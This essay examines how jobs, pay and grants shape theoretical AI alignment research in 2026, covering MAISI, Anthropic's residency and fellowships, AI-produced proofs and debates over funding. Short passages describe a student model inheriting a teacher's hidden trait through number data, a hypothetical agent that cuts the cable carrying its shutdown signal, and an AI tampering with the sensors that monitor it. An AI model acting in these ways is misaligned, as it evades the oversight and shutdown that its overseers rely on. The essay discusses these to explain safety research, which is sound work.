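MAISI's subject seems closer to the Alignment Research Center's than to agent foundations. MAISI aims to develop reusable methods for quantifying the risks of AI. Tsimerman described the central problem as working out, from the numbers inside a neural network, what the network has learned and how it makes decisions. *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, argued that mathematics is critical to understanding the theoretical foundation of a technology precisely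 and rigorously. That aim is broad enough to include a theory of agents, but his examples are about existing networks.

When peer review would be too slow, MAISI will publish lecture notes and blog posts. Tsimerman said the institute would be "thrilled to be scooped" by anyone who solved the problem first. This approach could be riskier for assistant professors than for tenured ones, because they may need journal papers to keep their jobs.

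That could change. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that the relative merits of different kinds of mathematical work are changing rapidly and that academic incentives must change too. It also recommends publishing in a wider range of formats, including exposition and databases, and forming partnerships with industry and government that would advance AI safety, among other things. If hiring committees followed this advice, a semester at MAISI would be less of a risk for a junior mathematician. But the recommendations don't bind mathematics departments, which usually change their hiring standards slowly.

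### The Anthropic Residency

Professors who come to MAISI will presumably go back to their universities, whereas the Anthropic Residency is for people who want to move into AI research full-time. Anthropic invited applications until 22 November 2026 from professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who had led ambitious work. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and the pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

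A six-week placement therefore pays about $40,000 to $58,000. Iliad and PIBBSS's six-week residency in early 2026 paid $6,000 to $15,000, though it was open to less senior people. Six months at Anthropic pays $175,000 to $250,000, more than Abram Demski requested for a full year.

An older Anthropic advertisement, *Resident*, describes stays of 6 to 12 months for people from other fields who wanted to become machine learning researchers. The new residency is shorter and aimed at more senior people. Each resident gets a mentor, time for private study and a computing budget, and Anthropic prefers them to work in San Francisco. It hopes all residents will be able to continue in AI research afterwards, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

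Residents have limited freedom to choose their research. They work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, matched to their interests and background. For the London version, Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a jobs website's summary of the listing, describes the work as empirical research on a scoped project. Applicants complete a technical assessment and a research discussion, and Anthropic looks for people who can implement ideas quickly. A theorist who spends two years thinking about what an agent is would be a poor match, and even the longest placement is a sixth of the time that Alex Altair expected to need for a first substantial paper.

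Evan Hubinger, a potential mentor, used to work at MIRI and now leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment methods. His career shows that someone from MIRI can do well at a lab, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic wants MIRI's old research agenda.

Some theoretical work fits Anthropic's fellowship, which lists subliminal learning among its earlier fellows' research topics. In the main experiments, researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers acquired the same trait, even though the numbers had no visible connection with owls. This generally happened only when both models started from the same or closely matched parameters.

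A short calculation helps explain why. Suppose giving the teacher its trait changes its parameters by a small vector t. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the parameters affect the model's outputs on some set of inputs. The teacher's outputs then change by about Jt. If the student starts with the teacher's original parameters and takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between their outputs, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJt. The inner product of this direction with t is |Jt|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the models start from different parameters, because the same J no longer describes both.

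A mathematician could contribute a result like this within a few months, and it is clearly useful to developers because it shows that filtering a model's outputs may not remove its bad traits. But the result starts from an experiment on existing models. Learning theorists could find many such problems at Anthropic, while agent foundations researchers would find few unless a mentor shared their interests.

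### Pay and freedom compared

Philosophers and other conceptual researchers can earn similar amounts at Anthropic. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, from January to May 2027. It is open to people with doctorates or equivalent experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. The main task is to improve how Claude reasons about questions that have no single checkable answer. For example, a philosopher might write hard cases in ethics and turn them into tests or training exercises. Fellows can also use Claude on open problems in their own field, which leaves some room for conceptual alignment research, though the fellowship doesn't seem intended to produce work such as essays on corrigibility.

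People with less experience can apply to the Anthropic Fellows Program. In its advertisement for early 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for four months of empirical work on its own priorities. The table below converts the advertised pay into annual amounts, although a six-week contract doesn't provide a full year's income.

| Position | Annual equivalent | Length | Choice of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
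| Anthropic Residency | $350,000–$500,000 | Six weeks to six months | From problems that Anthropic outlines |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellow | $300,000–$500,000 | Four months | A scoped project matched to the fellow |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About $200,000 | Four months | An empirical project within Anthropic's priorities |
| Resolution, in Berkeley | $236,000–$930,000 | Open-ended | Within the team's research |
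| Forethought, senior research fellow | About $176,000–$203,000 | Open-ended | The researcher's own |
| Iliad and PIBBSS residency | $52,000–$130,000 | Six weeks | Chosen with a mentor |
| MATS | About $77,000, plus housing and meals | 12 weeks | Within a mentor's area |

Anthropic pays fellows more than twice as much as MATS, even those with little experience, though MATS makes up part of the difference by providing housing and meals in Berkeley or London. MATS also gives fellows on its technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, which is very useful for experiments but of little use to someone who works mainly with definitions.

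For senior people, the pay gap between labs and nonprofits has narrowed. Resolution's L5 salary of $451,000 is near the top of the Residency's range, and the job is ongoing. Resolution has also hired a team to work on agent foundations, so a theorist with the right record can now earn high pay working on that subject. Very few theorists have such an offer, though. Most would be comparing the Residency with a fellowship or an individual grant.

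The best choice also depends on what the person wants to do next. A probability theorist who is curious about neural networks could learn a great deal from six months at Anthropic, with access to models and experienced colleagues that a nonprofit would struggle to match. Someone who already has a research agenda would have to put it aside. The short contract limits the interruption, but the pay may make it hard to go back, and Anthropic hopes at least some residents will stay.

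MATS offers newcomers a way into the less empirical work, and has listed both Demski and the Alignment Research Center as theory mentors. Some knowledge of philosophy helps when working with Demski. A strong mathematician without philosophy could still be an acceptable fit, but might struggle to see "what assumptions and theorems are useful/interesting".

### AI proofs and the demand for theorists

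Labs and nonprofits are recruiting mathematicians while AI systems are taking over some of the work mathematicians do. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models made an important discovery in geometry. Tsimerman, who had tried to solve the problem, called the result "a really impressive piece of work".

Resolution has already used AI for the mathematics behind its own research. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how one researcher there directed AI agents to formalise the resolution of singularities, which means writing the proof in a language that a computer can check. The theorem shows that a suitable change of coordinates can turn shapes with sharp points or self-crossings into much simpler ones. Singular learning theorists need it because the sets of equally good solutions in a neural network often have such points, and the simpler coordinates let them calculate the learning coefficient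 λ.

The researcher first worked with agents on two plans, a general outline that people could follow and a 112-page version broken into small steps. A lead agent then assigned other agents to work out the mathematics, write it in the proof language Lean and check progress. They produced about 600,000 lines of code in roughly a week. The computing cost an estimated $135,000, or about 23 cents a line. Resolution has since used the resulting library to extend parts of the theory.

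That is close to the $144,000 Demski asked for to fund a year's research. An employer could therefore have to choose between a theorist's salary and a large run of AI agents. But the agents followed a plan based on the existing literature to formalise a theorem that people had proved decades earlier. A person still had to know that this theorem was worth having in a form other programs could build on.

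Whether AI-generated proofs lead to fewer jobs depends partly on how much of the work is proving things. Suppose a theorist spends 40% of the working year on proofs and the rest on choosing problems, finding definitions and explaining results. If AI did all the proving, the theorist could finish a year's work in 0.6 years, and so produce about 1.7 times as much each year. An employer with a fixed list of problems could replace five theorists with three. An employer with far more problems than it can afford to study would get more research for each salary, and might hire more people.

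Alignment seems closer to the second case. AISI has published long lists of open problems, Vanessa Kosoy has more problems than CORAL can work on, and several employers have only recently obtained large budgets. But the effect will vary between researchers. For someone who spends 90% of the year on proofs, the same calculation gives a tenfold increase in output, so an employer may need far fewer such specialists. AI proofs change very little directly for a conceptual researcher who rarely proves anything.

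People also still have to choose the definitions used in a formal proof. Suppose an AI system proves that a proposed agent always stops after receiving a shutdown signal, and Lean confirms the proof. The agent could still cut the cable that carries the signal, and the theorem would remain true. Someone has to notice that the definition of a safe shutdown should have covered the cable. Agent foundations and conceptual researchers spend much of their time on this sort of problem, so their skills could become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce, unless AI soon becomes good at this too.

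Some of the new work is making AI's results usable. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column about AI and mathematics, reported in November that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs. The mathematicians at the Harvard summit wanted subject experts to guide the building of reusable libraries of formal proofs. Both jobs require understanding the mathematics, though either might last only until AI can do it better.

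Theorem proving will also become a less reliable way to select applicants. CORAL's demand for original theorems was a good test of ability when applicants had to find the proofs themselves, but they can now get much more help from a good AI system. An employer may learn more by asking applicants why their theorem was worth proving.

### Can AI judge research proposals?

Anthropic gave a similar reason for wanting senior people in its Residency. It argued that as models improve, the most valuable skill in AI research is increasingly choosing an agenda and deciding which projects deserve the effort. Residents will nevertheless start on problems that Anthropic's researchers have framed. This makes sense as training, since new arrivals may not know which problems matter, but Anthropic won't immediately use that skill.

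The claim also depends on models being worse than people at this sort of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which Anthropic lists among the papers from its fellows programme, tested this for AI safety. The researchers had models choose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs, then compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

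Guessing would give 50%, so the best model had a little over a third of the human advantage over chance. Even that may overstate its ability, because random guesses on 92 pairs would match at least 55 of the labels, or about 60%, roughly 4% of the time. The researchers tested more than one model, which makes it more likely that at least one would do this well by luck. The gap between the model's 60% and the human 77% is harder to attribute to chance, although the human figure is also an estimate.

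Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two models scored near chance and one, OpenAI's new flagship, scored below it. A score slightly under 50% doesn't show that a model's judgement is worse than random guessing, because random guesses on 92 pairs would often score between 40% and 60%. But the rerun gives no sign that this kind of judgement has improved along with mathematical ability.

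This supports Anthropic's view that people with good research judgement are still worth hiring, but it is weaker evidence for hiring senior mathematicians in particular. The labels came from experts, and a number theorist new to alignment might not agree with them much more often than a model does. Good judgement may carry over between subjects, as Anthropic expects, but *TASTE* didn't test that.

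Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of whether a proposal is good. Experts don't always agree, and the field hasn't settled which of its agendas will work. MIRI's leaders and its agent foundations team knew the research equally well but reached opposite conclusions about whether it was worth continuing. A test labeled by the leaders would have scored a model's answer as wrong if it matched the team's.

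Meanwhile, Anthropic is paying people to improve its models' judgement. Its conceptual reasoning fellows will build training environments for the questions that depend most on expert judgement, and AI safety is one of the fields it has in mind. If they succeed, the advantage *TASTE* found for humans could shrink. Tsimerman can return to his professorship if his skills are no longer needed in alignment, but he is also unsure about the future of mathematics.

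## Whether jobs and grants decide which theory gets done

Until 2026 very few employers would pay for theoretical or conceptual alignment research, and people in the field explain this in three ways. Some say funders have looked at the work and doubt it will help. Others say funders might value it, but hiring and grantmaking favour quick results that outsiders can easily assess. Still others think there is money for good theory, but too few people who can choose a direction, run a group and persuade a donor to back it.

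The remedy depends on why posts are scarce. If the doubts are justified, the shortage isn't a problem, because the money does more good elsewhere. If the cause is a bias towards quick results, the remedy would be longer grants and better judges. If there are too few leaders, training more would take years, and extra money would help only slowly.

### Testing the explanations against the cases

| Situation | If funders doubt the work | If funders favour quick results | If leaders are scarce |
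|---|---|---|---|
| A well-funded employer has run a theory team for years | It closes the team when it loses confidence | It closes the team early, or never starts one | It keeps the team while someone can lead it |
| Well-known researchers ask for money | They get it only if funders think the theory relevant | They get it if they can promise results soon | They get it quickly |
| An employer advertises senior posts | Few such advertisements appear | The posts are for well-defined projects | Some posts stay empty |
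| A funder starts offering long grants | Little changes | Much more theory gets done | Little changes at first |

MIRI is the clearest case for doubting that employers' demand for quick results decides which theory gets done. Its leaders paid for agent foundations for about ten years before they lost confidence in it, which an employer looking for quick results is unlikely to have done. They cared about speed because they thought powerful AI might arrive before the research could help, not because they needed something to show donors.

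The constraint at the Alignment Research Center looks more like a shortage of leaders. Its theory team stayed at around four people while Paul Christiano worked for the US government, and it began planning to expand when he came back. Forethought advertised for senior research fellows in October 2025, and a year later it listed none among its newcomers. But its director had also worried about affording everyone he wanted, so a lack of candidates may not be the reason.

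The UK's Alignment Project is evidence for the opposite view. It attracted more than 800 applications, and if even a tenth came from people able to supervise two postdocs, there were 80 potential leaders of small groups, though supervising two postdocs is much easier than founding an institute. AISI also required clear outputs, so we can't tell from its list of winners how many good theorists had no definite outputs to promise.

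Resolution is the most informative case because it gave several people a new employer, but their subject stayed much the same. Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who had depended on donations and grants, got jobs in agent foundations. Jeremy Gillen, who announced their team, shared the doubts of MIRI's leaders about what such work could achieve in a short time, so a sudden rise in confidence doesn't explain the new jobs. Founders with good reputations had asked for a large sum and got it within weeks.

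That supports the idea that leaders were scarce, with two reservations. First, Coefficient Giving had far more to spend in 2026 than in 2024, so the same founders might have failed two years earlier. Second, most of Resolution's plans concern learning theory, debate and automated research, so its main funder may not particularly want to pay for agent foundations. If so, the team has salaries because Resolution's directors are free to decide whom to hire.

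Theory probably received a larger share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants than of AI safety funding as a whole. Because one enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded there, this suggests that funders are more divided over theory than uniformly doubtful of it, though the larger share could also reflect the main donor's liking for unusual work. CORAL's failed appeal on Manifund, which drew no comments, fits all three explanations equally well.

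### An argument about ambition

Dan Braun, who works on interpretability, wrote in May 2026 that the median AI safety researcher should choose much more ambitious problems (*Dan Braun's Shortform*). Braun mainly wanted to thank people who had taken risks on ambitious research that had not worked out, but the remark that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" started an argument.

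Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed about jobs, many of which are at AI companies that push their staff towards whatever problems matter to the company now. He disagreed about funding, saying he could not think of any ambitious direction he wanted the field to encourage more. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center, whose board he sits on, had pursued its work. He thought interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because it took people who could have done other work. He also thought its ambitious mood had made the research worse, and wished the researchers had become pragmatic sooner or made more careful claims about their progress.

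Braun replied with a list of ambitious work that seemed worth the risk: some interpretability, deep learning theory, agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. Someone, apparently Shlegeris again, answered that they were glad about Byrnes but not excited about encouraging more people into deep learning theory or agent foundations. The two therefore disagreed mostly about the value of the research. How much someone expects from agent foundations will determine whether they see its small budget as a sensible decision or a bias.

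All four kinds of work receive some funding, as Braun acknowledged. The complaint was about how much income researchers give up by choosing them. Braun expected that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by joining a lab and doing less ambitious safety research. That estimate may be too high. If Byrnes earned $150,000 a year, ten times as much would be $1.5 million, nearly three times the $550,000 that one reader said Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers. But a threefold difference in pay would still discourage many people from choosing this work, even if no funder rejected a proposal.

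Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, could quickly think of about $40 million in grants from the past year for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. He counted only people who were trying to reduce the risk of misalignment and knew the literature on LessWrong well. He said this was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent, and more than his own organisation had spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. He thought it limited how strong the incentives against such work could be, though he didn't think it settled the argument. He also wanted to spend more.

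Forty million dollars would pay for about 190 researchers for a year at what Scott Garrabrant cost MIRI in 2023. The field had perhaps a few dozen full-time theorists in 2025, so the grants must cover several years, many people who would not count as theorists, or costs other than salaries. Nadeau also said that much of the money dated from the previous few months. That recent money could not have influenced anyone who left theory in 2023 or 2024, and those people may not come back just because conditions have improved.

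Adam Shai, who developed a new mathematical approach to interpretability with support from PIBBSS, wasn't sure that incentives were the main problem. He thought funding for ambitious research was available but that applicants had to meet a higher standard, which seemed reasonable because such research is harder to do well. He noticed that the people with the most ambitious plans tend to have the least experience. His advice was to do good ambitious research and let others see it. His own career partly supports this. He was an experienced academic when he came to alignment, but he still needed a programme willing to back an early idea.

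Another participant said the difficulty was in judging proposals. Ambitious ones are often so hard to follow that only a few dozen people could evaluate them seriously, and those people usually have strong opinions and favourite projects of their own. The 10 to 20 people the participant would want to read applications are the same people they would want for everything else. This connects two of the explanations, because a grantmaker who can't find a qualified judge has to rely on milestones and publications, which favour quick results.

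Part of that problem might be easy to fix. Braun thought funders asked top interpretability researchers about far fewer proposals than those researchers could handle, and expected the same in other areas. Training more judges looks harder. MATS put a lot of effort into developing its participants' research judgement, at least until 2024, but others in the exchange thought the results were mixed or poor. One reason they gave was that nobody had a good way to tell whether a participant's judgement had improved.

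### Drifting towards easier problems

John Wentworth made a harsher argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth assumed that the field worked mostly on easy problems instead of the ones that could decide whether humanity survives, and tried to explain how this had happened.

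His main explanation doesn't assume bad motives. Alice and Bob, two imaginary graduates, enter alignment through a short programme or grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that the Alignment Research Center first became known for. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He continues, and funders keep paying him because they can easily measure his progress, even if they can't easily measure its value to humanity. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be working on problems like Bob's.

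An invented example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 100 theorists and 100 experimenters start together, and each must renew a grant every year. The theorists have no paper for the first three years, so only 60% pass each renewal, compared with 90% of the experimenters. After two renewals, 36 theorists and 81 experimenters remain, and theory's share has fallen from half to 31%, even though nobody has changed their mind about which research matters more. If the first renewal came after three years, when the theorists had something to show, most of this difference might disappear.

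Alice, however, leaves before anyone cuts off her funding. A longer grant would have kept her only if she thought another year might help, and perhaps she was right that it wouldn't. Wentworth's model therefore predicts some drift toward easy problems even with very patient funders. He pointed out that it also allows for the possibility that those problems are the right ones.

Wentworth described a version of the same process inside companies. The head of an AI lab needs a safety strategy and consults two thinkers. One believes that racing to build advanced AI is incompatible with safety, while the other holds views that someone could stretch to permit it. The executive adopts a version of the second thinker's views. Wentworth called the three Sam, Eliezer and Paul, almost certainly referring to Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In this story, the company can choose the adviser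 whose theory suits it, so it doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

His other explanation is psychological. Carol, also imaginary, is studying latent knowledge and realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She wonders whether the problem could be solved without relying on accurate sensors, can't see where to begin, and goes back to something easier. Later she justifies this, perhaps by saying that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that partial progress is useful, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest.

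This part of the argument is weaker because it is hard to test. Wentworth says that someone avoiding a hard problem will always find another rationalisation, so no reason Carol gives could count in her favour. Yet mathematicians often begin with special cases for good reasons. The Alignment Research Center studies small artificial networks because its methods don't yet work on large ones, and it would be difficult to tell this from avoidance using Wentworth's description. He apologised in advance for being unfair to the people he described, and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments that their research doesn't help.

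In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, PIBBSS co-founder Nora Ammann gave a different account of why theorists move towards experiments. She remained optimistic about theory, but had seen many attractive theoretical ideas come to nothing because the researchers had no feedback to guide them. She argued that theory alone is a poor guide to what to work on next or whether research is making progress. On this view, a theorist who experiments on an existing AI model may be trying to find out whether an idea is wrong, rather than avoiding the problem.

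Lucas Teixeira, then the programme's research director, also favoured immediate feedback from present-day AI systems. Adam Scholl asked him whether PIBBSS would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, who did not seem to depend on such feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira thought it would. He expected that Carnot and Shannon had benefited from contact with the industry of their time, and said he objected only to the idea that people must do a great deal of philosophy before any contact with real systems. They agreed that important theories usually draw on some observation, and disagreed mainly about how soon and how directly theorists need it. The three examples can't settle this, because we rarely hear about people who worked the same way and failed.

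Another objection came from a participant in Braun's exchange, who thought that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting directions that they don't yet know how to scale up. They preferred to encourage creative and beautiful research, and expected it to uncover more important phenomena in the long run.

Wentworth blamed recruitment for much of the problem. Effective altruism student clubs had supplied many newcomers, most of them fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thought people generally needed the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist to see how to approach the hardest problems, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He wanted physicists to form a community largely separate from the existing field, and cited the participants at an early Iliad conference as promising examples. Iliad's fellowships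 and MAISI's semesters for professors now do something similar. Two participants in Braun's exchange doubted that good judgement in another science carries over to alignment. The early cohorts of these programmes may provide some evidence about whether it does.

### The skills that safety teams hired for

In 2024, MATS published *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on interviews with people at AI safety organisations about their hiring needs. The report sorts researchers into Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers. Connectors link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Iterators are strong experimentalists who test and improve ideas quickly. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most valuable as managers and communicators.

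In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd of MATS summarised the finding that employers had little demand for Connectors. Connectors are hard to find and often take years to develop. Kidd thought the ideal training would last 12 to 24 months, but MATS then offered ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. MATS also chose participants to suit its mentors' existing projects rather than for their own research ideas, so it is not surprising that most were Iterators.

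This demand is low partly because a safety team with an agenda needs people to carry it out, and a new member with a different agenda may be a distraction. But Kidd also observed that the few successful Connectors usually build organisations, teams or grant programmes around themselves. Connectors, who have trouble getting hired, are therefore also the people most likely to create posts for others.

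This makes it hard to tell a shortage of leaders from a bias towards quick results. If no employer pays someone to spend two years developing an agenda, that person is unlikely to be leading a group five years later. Donors then see few leaders and conclude that talent is the limit. At Demski's rate, supporting one promising theorist for two years would cost $288,000. If one in five became able to lead a group, each new leader would cost about $1.4 million, little more than 1% of Resolution's base grant. The success rate is a guess, but even if it were much lower, the expense would be modest for the largest funders.

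The 2026 advertisements from Resolution and Anthropic suggest that demand has grown for people who have already shown they can choose a research direction. These jobs do little for a future Connector who still needs several years of mentoring.

### Evidence from biomedical funding

Braun said incentives probably work the same way in any research field. Economists have studied the question most closely in biomedicine, where public records show who got which grant and what they published.

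*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of paying for research. During the period studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported selected scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. It also gave scientists who lost its support time to wind down. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health paid for a defined project over a shorter period, and renewal depended more on what the project had produced.

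The economists followed 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the institute's scientists, then compared how each group's output changed. Appointment was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The institute's scientists also moved into newer topics. They failed more often too, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment.

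This fits the idea that long, forgiving support leads to more exploration, with more successes and more failures. But the institute did not choose its scientists at random, and it may have spotted people whose publication records didn't yet show that they were about to do outstanding work. It also gave them prestige and generous budgets, so the results can't be attributed entirely to the length of the support.

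Some of the result probably carries over to alignment theory, since a theorist with five secure years could safely spend two of them on an idea that fails. Funding ten theorists for five years at Garrabrant's cost would take about $10.4 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving has given MAISI to start with. But the scientists in the study had already succeeded in an established subject with journals and experts to judge them, so Demski or Garrabrant would be a closer match than someone finishing an Iliad fellowship. A funder would also find it harder to notice successes in alignment theory, because citations are a poor guide in a field where a few dozen people might cite each other. A funder who expects very powerful AI within three years also has much less reason to offer five years of funding.

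In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) asked how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. The National Institutes of Health sometimes invite applications on a specified topic. Myers measured how closely each of these calls matched scientists' earlier work, then examined who applied and how this varied with the money on offer. Scientists were much less likely to apply for topics further from their own, and even a small change of direction took substantial extra funding. Myers also found that targeted grants tended to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

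Changing topic should be easier for a mathematician, who needs textbooks and several months, than for a biologist, who may need new equipment, new staff and a different kind of animal. It still isn't easy. Vanessa Kosoy's agenda takes a long time to learn, and someone who has spent ten years on one theory usually has strong views about its importance. The awards from the UK's Alignment Project look consistent with Myers's result. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists known for their work on information and incentives, are studying both for AI systems. Bei Jiang is applying statistical methods for rare events to rare AI failures.

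If theorists behave like the scientists Myers studied, a slightly larger grant will rarely lead an agent foundations researcher to switch to experimental work. But the pay gap between a nonprofit and a frontier lab is much larger than the usual difference between two grants, and might be enough to cause a switch. Money probably influences newcomers most, since they have less to give up and often choose a first topic from what a mentor or employer offers.

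### Leaving, changing topic and describing the work

Money can influence who stays in theory, what those people work on, and how they describe their work. Researchers' own accounts help to separate these effects, which people often group together.

Jobs and grants most visibly affect who stays. Demski stayed in agent foundations by accepting much less than he thought he could earn elsewhere. A researcher with large debts or more dependants might have had to leave, so who remains depends partly on who can afford to.

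Employers and funders also turn people away for reasons unrelated to their research. Ngo reported in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution offered him a job in agent foundations in 2026 and withdrew it after he had signed. Its leaders worried that his public political statements would make it harder to hire others, especially academics new to alignment. According to Ngo, Geoffrey Irving said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing statements. A commenter who found some of Ngo's attitudes distasteful thought Resolution was right to worry. A few months after the argument about Braun's post, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for Wentworth over public statements. He and Ngo both favour ambitious theory, and they lost support in the same year.

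Ngo concluded that Resolution would be a worse place for open-ended thinking than he had hoped. He suggested that it might mainly want people for research directions it had already worked out, as he thought the Alignment Research Center did, and said this would not be a totally unreasonable choice. One withdrawn offer is weak evidence about how Resolution treats ideas, since its concern was over recruitment, and the agent foundations team it did hire has considerable freedom. But Ngo had a reasonable point that younger researchers without savings may be less willing to say what they think.

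Clear statements that money changed someone's topic are rarer. In one of the most direct, Anders Sandberg recalls that early researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes took less relevant work to pay the bills. They kept their main interests and returned to them when the institute had more money. Losing their time still mattered, because a group of four people can't easily spare anyone.

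PIBBSS is a more ambiguous case. In 2024 Kidd observed that large AI safety funders had moved towards applied research and away from agent foundations and interpretability. He worried that PIBBSS was moving from unusual basic research towards mainstream interpretability, which he thought might bring in more money but would be a mistake. Ammann gave a different reason for the change. After two years she wasn't entirely happy with the programme's research results and had come to think that theory needed more contact with experiments. She supported having 10–15% of fellows do empirical machine learning, or one or two in a group of 12, and would start to worry above 20%, or at three fellows.

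Her explanation is believable, and she kept a limit on the share of experimental work, which someone interested only in attracting funders would have had less reason to do. But it doesn't rule out an influence from money. Funders and programme directors read the same essays and talk to the same people, so the same arguments may have convinced both groups. An organisation's work can also change without any change in its beliefs, because applicants propose whatever they think will get funded.

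The strongest claims that an employer changed the work itself concern frontier labs. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo recounts that by around 2018 researchers had proposed three related methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people: Christiano's iterated amplification, Irving's debate and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling. Several of the people involved then worked on training language models with human feedback. Ngo argues that this engineering soon had little to do with the proposals' theoretical merits and looked much like the work of someone who only wanted more capable models.

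Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, so some of this is first-hand, but he is also arguing openly against the strategy that OpenAI's safety researchers followed. Christiano has defended the work on human feedback and thinks it made little difference to the effect of ChatGPT. He may also have believed that researchers had to get simple human feedback working before trying anything more elaborate. He left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, so the job had not made him lose interest in theory. He had the reputation to raise money for a new group, but most employees who wanted to return to theory would not have had it.

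At OpenAI, John Schulman worked on WebGPT, a system that let a language model look things up online. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, roughly because a model that could check its facts would be more honest. That attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The argument about honesty may have been sincere and even partly right, but it made a useful product easier to count as safety research.

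Ngo applies some of this criticism to himself. He once voted strongly against a post that questioned the alignment community's attitude to AI companies, and now thinks he did so for fear of alienating OpenAI. He also admits that he accepted Resolution's offer without thinking carefully enough about how incentives might be affecting him. People rarely notice this kind of influence at the time, which makes such admissions useful and is a reason to treat denials cautiously.

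Theorists who rely on grants also have reason to choose their words carefully. In 2015, Nate Soares could say that MIRI looked for problems that would remain unsolved even if the alignment challenge were far simpler, while an applicant to the Alignment Project had to describe outputs and a plan for getting people to use them. A theorist studying tiling could do exactly the same mathematics and call it research on AI systems that build their successors. But a theorist who promises a working tool within two years has to spend part of that time building it.
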